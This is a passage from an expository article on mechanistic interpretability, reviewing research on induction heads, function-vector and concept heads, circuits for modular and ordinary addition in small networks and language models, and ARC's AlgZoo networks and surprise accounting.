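In a one-layer model of this kind, a head can relate only an earlier token, the current token, and the next one. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the score of "mind". Because where a head looks is separate from what it copies, a head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found mistakes like this in the weights of their models.

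In one model, ten of the 12 attention heads mostly copied. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised the probability of those tokens. This is a crude form of in-context learning because it relies on what the model memorised in training about which tokens tend to follow others.

Even in these one-layer models, which have no neurons, knowing the parts did not give a person a grasp of the whole. Elhage and colleagues thought that no algorithm remained to be discovered, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what a single head copies has 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding the models to understanding a large database, in which a person can look up any entry but cannot keep all of them in mind.

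### Two heads in sequence

With two layers, a model can learn a more general rule. Take the text "red fox saw red", where each word is one token and the model has to predict what follows the second "red". In the first layer, a previous-token head looks from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that earlier token to the current token's total. In the second layer, the induction head calculates its keys from these records. Its query at the second "red" matches any position whose record is "red". Suppose a match gives a dot product of 6 and everything else gives 0:

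| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Dot product | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | fox | red | 6 | 99.3% |
| 3 | saw | fox | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | red | saw | 0 | 0.2% |

The induction head gives nearly all its attention to "fox" and copies it, which raises the score of "fox" as the next token. The same rule applies to any tokens, so after "A B … A" the head predicts B. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start of the text and does almost nothing.

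A one-layer model cannot do this because the heads in a layer work in parallel. When a head in the first layer calculates the key for "fox", the total for that position contains only "fox" and its place in the text. The previous-token head adds its record of "red" too late for any other head in that layer to use it.

Studying one head alone would not reveal the mechanism either. The previous-token head appears to use the previous word to help predict the next one, and Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who missed its connection to the induction head would completely misunderstand its role. The induction head attends to useful positions, but its attention pattern doesn't show how it finds them. The single heads are not separable, so the pair is a better unit of study.

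The researchers tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the tokens the account predicted. Their weights also fit the account. On a summary measure of each head's weights, all the induction heads strongly tended to match identical tokens and to copy what they attended to.

They later discovered a bug in the software behind one of their diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction didn't change the main mechanism, but it showed that the original account of the circuit had been too simple, even for a model this small.

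### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in 34 models. These included models with one to six layers, with or without ordinary neurons, and a "full-scale" series ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with neurons, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head had to attend to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score.

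The researchers measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In all their models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. The one-layer models developed no induction heads and gained little of the advantage.

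The models' predictions changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the design of some models to make induction heads easier to form. In these models, each key is a mixture of a token's own key and the previous token's:

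new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixture does the job of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough to form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models went through the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models miss the improvement because they can't form induction heads, rather than because they lack some other benefit of depth.

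The most direct evidence came from ablations. In small models without neurons, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning that the team measured. In small models with neurons it also did damage, but some of the ability could have come from neurons and heads working together. The team had no ablations for the full-scale models. They rated their evidence as follows:

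| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and the known mechanism |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations only |

Olsson and colleagues suggest a plausible alternative explanation for the correlations. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Large models have more heads, so they could have mechanisms that small ones have no room for. The coincidence in timing is also weaker evidence in the large models, because the team had saved only about 15 snapshots of each.

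Their measure also misses most of what makes large models better. After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score, even though large models predict much better overall. Most of the large models' lead over small ones appears within the first ten tokens of a text, and the measure starts at the 50th token.

Olsson and colleagues found some heads in their largest model that copied random sequences and also did something more sophisticated. One attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. The researchers proposed that large models do most of their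 in-context learning with induction heads that match similar things as well as identical ones. These examples make the idea plausible, but the team chose them selectively and did not test what would happen without those heads.

### The same behaviour from a different circuit

There is strong evidence that induction heads in different models do the same thing, but weaker evidence that they do it in the same way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 sometimes uses another method. In the example above, an earlier head would find the first "red" and copy its position, 1, to the second "red". The induction head would then add one and look at position 2. The prediction would still be "fox", but a researcher who expected a previous-token head would misread the circuit.

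There is still good reason to expect the behaviour to recur. Trott points out that induction heads work on tokens, which every language model processes, and that knowing what followed a token last time obviously helps a model predict the next one. This is a reason to generalise, as shared ancestry is for ion channels, although it predicts a shared function and not a shared circuit. Training conditions also matter. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that induction heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

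### Nanda's case for toy language models

Neel Nanda, who worked on both Anthropic papers, used induction heads in 2022 to argue for more research on toy language models. He had trained and released 12 of them, with one to four layers. A person can read the text that goes into and comes out of these models, and they have less room for complicated processing in between. He acknowledged the objection that the aim is to understand real models, preferably very large ones, and gave two replies.

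His first was that some circuits found in toy models recur in large ones. He and his colleagues had found induction heads in every model they had examined with more than one layer. Knowing about them had also helped researchers explain how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary".

His second reply was that toy models teach people how to analyze the parts of a network. The division between where a head looks and what it copies came from toy models, and Nanda thought it held up well in larger ones. But he was less sure of this reply, because toy models can mislead, and some techniques that work well on them work less well elsewhere. Neurons were a particular gap, and at the time he knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in a transformer, the type of network that large language models use. This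 gap is large because, according to the 2021 paper, layers of neurons hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them.

Nanda guessed that lessons from toy models apply to large models well enough to justify a good deal of work on toy models, provided researchers test how far those lessons apply. He called this an open scientific question and expected to learn something important if he was wrong.

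He also thought induction heads seemed to be a core mechanism behind translation and few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words with their opposites, and the model applies the pattern to a new case. Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, but Olsson and colleagues had measured something else.

### Which heads learn from examples?

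*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested few-shot learning directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with a competing candidate, function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples show.

To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then give the model prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer show the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

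Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 per cent of heads by each measure. In seven of the models no head belonged to both groups, and in the others only 5 to 15 per cent did. Even so, the heads in each group scored higher on the other measure than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Earlier researchers, including a team that studied a model with 66 billion parameters, had found that few-shot accuracy fell when they removed induction heads, but some of those heads may have been doing both jobs.

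Yin and Steinhardt also saw accuracy fall when they first removed induction heads. They then removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. The gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

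The ranking reversed under the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than about 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from using "in-context learning" in two senses. Some disagreement remains because, in models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head did no more damage by this measure than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablations in small models.

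The comparison favors function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers, though mostly on different tasks, while they selected induction heads for their attention patterns on random text. When a head belongs to both groups, leaving it out of the ablation doesn't show which of its two abilities the model was using. Self-repair could also hide part of what induction heads do, although to change the ranking it would have to hide more of their contribution than of the function-vector heads'. These problems make the ranking less certain, but they aren't evidence that ordinary induction heads do most of the few-shot learning in large models.

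Induction heads may still be necessary for acquiring in-context learning. In Yin and Steinhardt's data, many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, while no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help function-vector heads form. Removing induction heads from a trained model cannot test this, because the function-vector heads have already formed.

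Induction heads also matter in fully trained models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion still beat chance, but by much less than before. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. The experiment removed every induction head, including any that also act as function-vector heads, so it does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But it shows that models can need induction heads to learn from meaningless sequences.

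### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Translation is a problem for a head that copies one token at a time, because words often consist of several tokens, and a word and its translation may have different numbers of them. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for heads that copy whole words in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

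Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and is about to produce "w". The researchers took a head's output at that point and inserted it into a run on a prompt that did not contain "waxwing". If this made "ax" more likely as the token after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word. They called the heads that did this most strongly concept induction heads. These tended to attend to the end of a word, while ordinary, token-level induction heads attended to the next token.

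The researchers then removed heads of each kind while the models continued lists of words. In Llama 2, the results were:

| Heads removed | Translations, synonyms and opposites | Copying nonsense tokens | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction heads | Accuracy fell | Little effect | Little effect |
| Token induction heads | Little effect | Copying failed | Little effect |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation because it has two ways to copy them. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but in Pythia the effect of removing the token heads was less clear.

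When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama 2 and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as a more compact expression with the same meaning. They compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people can grasp a written word's meaning but not its spelling or sound. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot". The analogy was useful because it suggested that there might be two routes and which errors to expect if one failed. It isn't evidence about whether brains and language models use similar circuits.

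A further experiment tested the concept heads and the function-vector heads separately. The researchers took the outputs of Llama 2's concept heads on a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and put them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Swapping the outputs of function-vector heads between prompts changed the language but kept the meaning. So few-shot translation seems to need one set of heads for the task and another for the meaning, and neither set does what the induction heads in the two-layer model did.

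The categories overlap somewhat. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head, and the translating head that Olsson and colleagues found could also copy random tokens. How much induction heads explain therefore depends on how broadly the term is defined. The narrow definition covers the heads that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, which the 2025 experiments link mainly to exact copying and meaningless sequences. If the term includes concept heads, induction heads explain more of what large models do, but nobody has worked out the circuits behind concept heads as fully as the one in the two-layer model.

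## Addition in small networks and in language models

Addition requires more calculation than copying an earlier token, and many different procedures give the same answers. It is therefore a harder test of whether large networks use the methods that researchers find in small ones. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks add, and others have looked for the same procedure in language models.

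### Adding by turning

Most work on small networks concerns modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon memorised the training pairs, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

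Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. A number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go around the circle. The network stores the position as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines the positions of a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

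cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

On a clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give the coordinates of their sum as 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, where 1 sits. The answer 1 scores cos(0) = 1, the answer 2 scores 0.87, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

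The correct answer always gets the highest score because a cosine is at most 1, and equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is a + b modulo p, then a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the angle 2πk(a + b − c)/p is a whole number of turns for every k. When the network adds the scores for several values of k, each term for the correct answer is therefore 1, and no other answer can have a higher total.

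With only one value of k, the correct answer wins by very little. On the clock it beats its neighbours by 0.13, and modulo 113 the margin would be less than 0.002. Adding more waves widens it. For 10 + 3 on the clock, with k = 1, 3 and 5:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
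| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The wave with k = 3 is not enough on its own to identify the answer, because it gives 5 and 9 the same score as 1. The other two waves rule those answers out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99.

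### Replacing parts of the network with formulas

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues first compared it with the network's weights and activations. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines for the five values of k. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with only one value of k.

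They then replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with the values the formulas gave. The loss, which was extremely low, rose by only 3 per cent, and accuracy did not change. Deleting any of the five waves from the output seriously harmed the network's performance. Deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts that the account leaves out were slightly harming the network's predictions.

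This is better evidence for composition than most of the earlier cases. Like the handmade curve detector, it tests whether the account can replace the component, but here the account covers a whole network, from input to output. Nanda and colleagues note that the network solves one simple task with a single circuit and that the analysis took a lot of manual effort. Larger models have more circuits and perform harder tasks.

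### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change to a network's design can change the algorithm it learns for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had constant attention, so each token got the same share whatever the input. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles.

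The standard network used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies values by attention weights, and both can depend on the input. With constant attention, the network can only add the vectors from the two positions before passing the result to the neurons.

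It therefore used another algorithm, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1. Their midpoints are at different distances from the centre, but all lie in the direction of 15 degrees, halfway between 12 and 1. The pairs 6 and 7, and 5 and 8, also add up to 1, and their midpoints lie in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All the midpoints for one answer are thus on a single line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1 (195 × 2 = 390, a full turn plus 30). The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons easily compute.

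The Pizza gives each answer c this score:

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first causes trouble when the two numbers are opposite each other, because all opposite pairs have the same midpoint. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Using several circles reduces the problem, because different pairs are opposite on different circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles and 100 per cent with six.

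The extra factor also gave them a way to tell the algorithms apart. In the Pizza, but not in the Clock, the correct answer's score should depend on the difference between a and b. They measured this dependence on a scale from 0, where the difference determines the score, to 1, where it is irrelevant. The value was 0.85 for the standard network and 0.17 for the one with constant attention.

With a looser test, someone who had only thought of the Clock could easily have mistaken the Pizza network for one, because the Clock formula also fits it fairly well. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its output and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that, in artificial outputs generated from each formula, the waves of either algorithm explained 81 per cent of the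 variance in the other's output.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two designs, in which attention depended partly on the input. As they increased this dependence, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher level of dependence, perhaps because extra width helps the neurons more than it helps attention. Some networks may use both algorithms, each on different circles.

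Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in clean circles, by a strict criterion. Among networks with two, three and four layers, the figures were 10, 12 and 6 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work. Circles do recur across studies of modular addition, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), citing this study among others, describes circular structure as a robust regularity, but this does not mean that most networks have it.

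These networks did the same task with nearly the same design, and all reached perfect accuracy on new pairs. Like the models of the crab's stomach circuit, they got the same results in different ways.

### Two explanations of one network

Two networks used different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. In another case, two teams studied networks with the same design and task but reached different conclusions about how the networks worked.

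The network received two shuffles of five cards and had to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing any two in a row always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group, and the numbers under modular addition form another.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle, and every group has several representations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2cos(w(a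 + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

Their evidence resembled that of Nanda and colleagues. Two representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the output scores. They also reported finding the product matrices in the neurons' activations. Deleting the main one raised the loss from almost zero to above the level expected from guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and concluded that the network tracks individual cards. For example, a neuron might test whether card 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle puts card 5 in some place i, and the second fills place 1 from some place j, so card 5 ends up in place 1 only if i = j. The neuron receives one input of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on i, and a second that depends on j in the same way but with the sign reversed, so the two cancel exactly when i = j.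 Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify the combined shuffle. All the shuffles that put a certain card in a certain place form a coset, and neurons in these networks also used other kinds of coset.

Most of the original evidence fits both explanations:

| Observation | Multiplying matrices | Tracking cosets |
|---|---|---|
| The output scores follow the pattern of a representation | Expected | Expected, since counting shared cosets gives a similar pattern |
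| Deleting the weights that match a representation ruins performance | Expected | Expected |
| Each input to a neuron takes only a few distinct values | Not expected | Expected |
| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduces the loss | Not expected | Expected |

The last row comes from an experiment Stander and colleagues designed to test their explanation. When a neuron's inputs don't cancel, the total may be positive or negative, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. The neuron then misses some of the cases where card 5 is in the wrong place, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to detect them. The absolute value makes negative totals positive, so one neuron can detect both kinds of case. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They also found no evidence that the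 networks multiply matrices, apart from one trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both earlier teams had missed. In their account, each matrix of a representation rearranges a small, fixed set of vectors, and each of the earlier explanations had described part of this mechanism. They also applied a stricter test, turning their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network faster than trying every input would. For 45 per cent of the networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent in a third of the time. For the rest, the guarantee was below 95 per cent. They could not get a useful guarantee using only the earlier explanations.

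Whichever account is right, the details vary from one network to the next. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. They found evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily, and against strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same circuits. If universality fails altogether, they say, small models might still teach some general principles, but the field should shift its effort to automated methods that work directly on the models people care about.

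### Waves in pre-trained language models

In ordinary addition, unlike modular addition, the answer keeps growing as the numbers being added grow, so a model needs some way of tracking the answer's size. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7 per cent of new questions right.

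They read off the answer the model would have given after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one, so the model estimates first and refines later. They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, on the scores that each layer added to the possible answers. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave with period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and one with period 5 raises those of numbers ending in 3 or 8. Only numbers ending in 8 fit both. Long waves give the approximate size, so if they place the answer within 4 of 106, it must be 108.

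Layers of neurons mainly estimated the size of the sum, and attention layers mainly worked out remainders. The model needed both long and short waves to add correctly, but removing the short waves from the neurons' output did not hurt performance, and neither did removing the long waves from the attention layers' output. Zhou and colleagues found the same mechanism in language models that had no further training on addition.

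GPT-2-XL acquired the short waves from ordinary text, whereas the network of Nanda and colleagues developed them while being trained on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed only the long waves and was less accurate. Its accuracy became perfect when they gave it a pre-trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers stored for each token. In several pre-trained models, these embeddings already contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

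*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, how the model splits text into tokens determines whether the waves appear. It also reports that models can learn similar representations of numbers that function in fundamentally different ways.

### A helix or a bag of rules?

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that language models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A helix combines a circle with a straight line, so a position on it can record both a remainder and a size. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of how language models multiply, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix has a causal role in addition and that models build the helix for a + b by manipulating those for a and b. This is the closest reported match to the Clock in language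 models.

Nikankin and colleagues argue instead in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each follow a simple rule. They classify one neuron in layer 30 as favouring answers between 4 and 6 and answers of the form 005. The tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05", but numbers further down the list, such as 948 and 891, fit neither rule. Many such neurons could together pick out the correct answer without any of them adding the numbers.

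Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Their method extends the earlier work on sparse autoencoders by linking features into circuits. When the model adds two numbers, one path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate might be in the nineties, and the last digits 6 and 9 give a 5, so the answer is 95. A blog post, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, compares the last-digit path to a memorised multiplication table, because a single feature responds to inputs that end in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs that end in 5. Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens in the model.

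These accounts are more compatible than they sound. A rule that favours every answer ending in 5 produces a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Fourier analysis breaks that pattern into waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The prominent waves that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL have four of these periods, all but 3⅓. Those waves could therefore come from adding angles, from a table of last digits, or from a mixture of the two. The match with a table is incomplete, because a perfect table would also produce a strong wave with a period of 3⅓.

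The dispute over shuffles had the same form. The output scores followed the pattern of a representation whether the network multiplied matrices or tracked cosets. Numbers with the same last digit also form a coset. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers had to find an intervention for which the explanations predicted different results. In a language model, mistakes might help show which method it uses. A model that adds angles on a circle with a period of 10 should tend to be off by one, since neighbouring digits are close together on the circle, whereas a faulty entry in a table could give any digit.

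Mistakes alone may not be decisive, because off-by-one errors can have other causes. *Close enough?* describes Wen and colleagues' work on a model whose errors in long sums, such as those with ten digits, were usually off by one. They trace these errors to noise in an internal signal for carrying, which sometimes pushes the signal across the boundary between digits. The review also cites Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The network that adds modulo 113 handles each number as one token and never has to carry, so studying it could not have led to either finding.

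### Three hours after ten o'clock

The fairest comparison would give a large model the small network's own task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) comes close by testing Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on questions about hours, days of the week and months. A network like the one Nanda and colleagues trained would find the time three hours after 10 o'clock by using circles on which 12 hours make a whole number of turns, which would give 1 directly. Llama first adds 10 and 3 as ordinary decimal numbers to get 13, then converts 13 to 1. It uses the same adder for days and months, with a different conversion at the end for each.

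The adder uses waves, and the study isolated 28 neurons that write to them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which discusses this result, gives the periods of the circles as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which is 7, 12 or 24. So even when the large model must give the same answers as the small network, it doesn't use the small network's algorithm from start to finish. One general adder is useful in a model that handles many forms of addition, but not in a network trained only on remainders. The study covers one model and three kinds of cyclic concept, and it warns against assuming that other models have the same mechanism.

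*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general adder is a reason to trust Llama on new sums, as long as the adder still determines the output. Someone who assumed from the small networks that Llama had a separate adder for each cycle would have no reason to expect its success with months to carry over to hours.

### Ingredients that recurred

Small transformers and language models with billions of parameters both represented numbers as points on circles, and both added several waves together so that only the correct answer got a high total. This makes sense because a circle is a natural way to represent anything that repeats, including remainders and last digits. But the periods differed. The values of k in the small networks were largely arbitrary, while the language models use periods that suit decimal notation, which they learned from text.

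No complete algorithm has clearly carried over from small networks to language models. The estimate of size has no counterpart in modular addition, and Llama computes an ordinary sum and then converts it instead of using a single modular step. It remains unclear whether language models use the central step of the Clock, which multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The helix account supports something like this step, while the rule-based account explains addition without it.

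The small networks still gave researchers a useful place to start. Zhou and colleagues point out that the waves they found in GPT-2-XL agree with the earlier result on modular addition, and that result gave researchers a reason to try Fourier analysis on a language model. But confirming an algorithm is much harder than recognising its parts. The networks that combine shuffles each have only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers could test every one, yet it took three papers to get from the first explanation to one that guarantees high accuracy for just under half of the networks.

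## Tiny networks that remain unexplained

The case for studying small networks assumes that a person can understand them completely. The networks that combine shuffles already give some reason to doubt this, but one might hope that even smaller networks would be easy to understand.

Even very small networks can be hard to understand fully. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that each learned one simple task. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers have put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, about 400 million times fewer than GPT-3 has, but have not fully understood it.

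The network with 432 parameters takes a list of ten numbers and has to output the position of the second-largest. For the shorter list 4, 7, 1, that would be the first position. A programmer could write code for this task in a few lines. The network is correct on 95.3 per cent of random lists.

### What ARC counts as an explanation

To explain why a network performs well, ARC wants an estimate of its accuracy deduced from its weights. This is a stricter standard than saying what each neuron responds to. Running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers measures its accuracy but doesn't explain it. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about the network's structure. Such an estimate can still be poor. For a network that chooses between ten positions, 10 per cent is a mechanistic estimate that ignores the weights.

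ARC grades these estimates in two ways. The first is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on a small network because each run takes so little computation. The 432-parameter network needs about 2,900 multiplications per list, so a thousand random lists take about three million, which an ordinary computer does in a fraction of a second. The typical error is then about 0.7 percentage points. But sampling does badly at rare events. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million samples, though someone who reasons from the weights might still find it. Estimating such low probabilities is one use ARC has in mind.

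The other measure is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) sets out. It counts surprise in bits. An outcome with a chance of one in two carries one bit, and an outcome with a chance of one in 2ⁿ carries n bits. The formula is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part grows whenever the explanation relies on something that could have been different. The second is how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems once you know the explanation.

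ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss that came up heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, takes one bit and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits. The lower half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the upper half, so one of the last gate's two inputs is always TRUE. Checking all the gates for this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

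ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. If training picked one network out of 1,024, for example, the number would be ten bits. When the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A list of facts can therefore be a good explanation of a network that memorised them, as long as nothing shorter exists. The definition's weakness is that nobody can measure the bits of optimisation directly from a trained network, so ARC has to judge whether the numbers match.

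### Ten parameters

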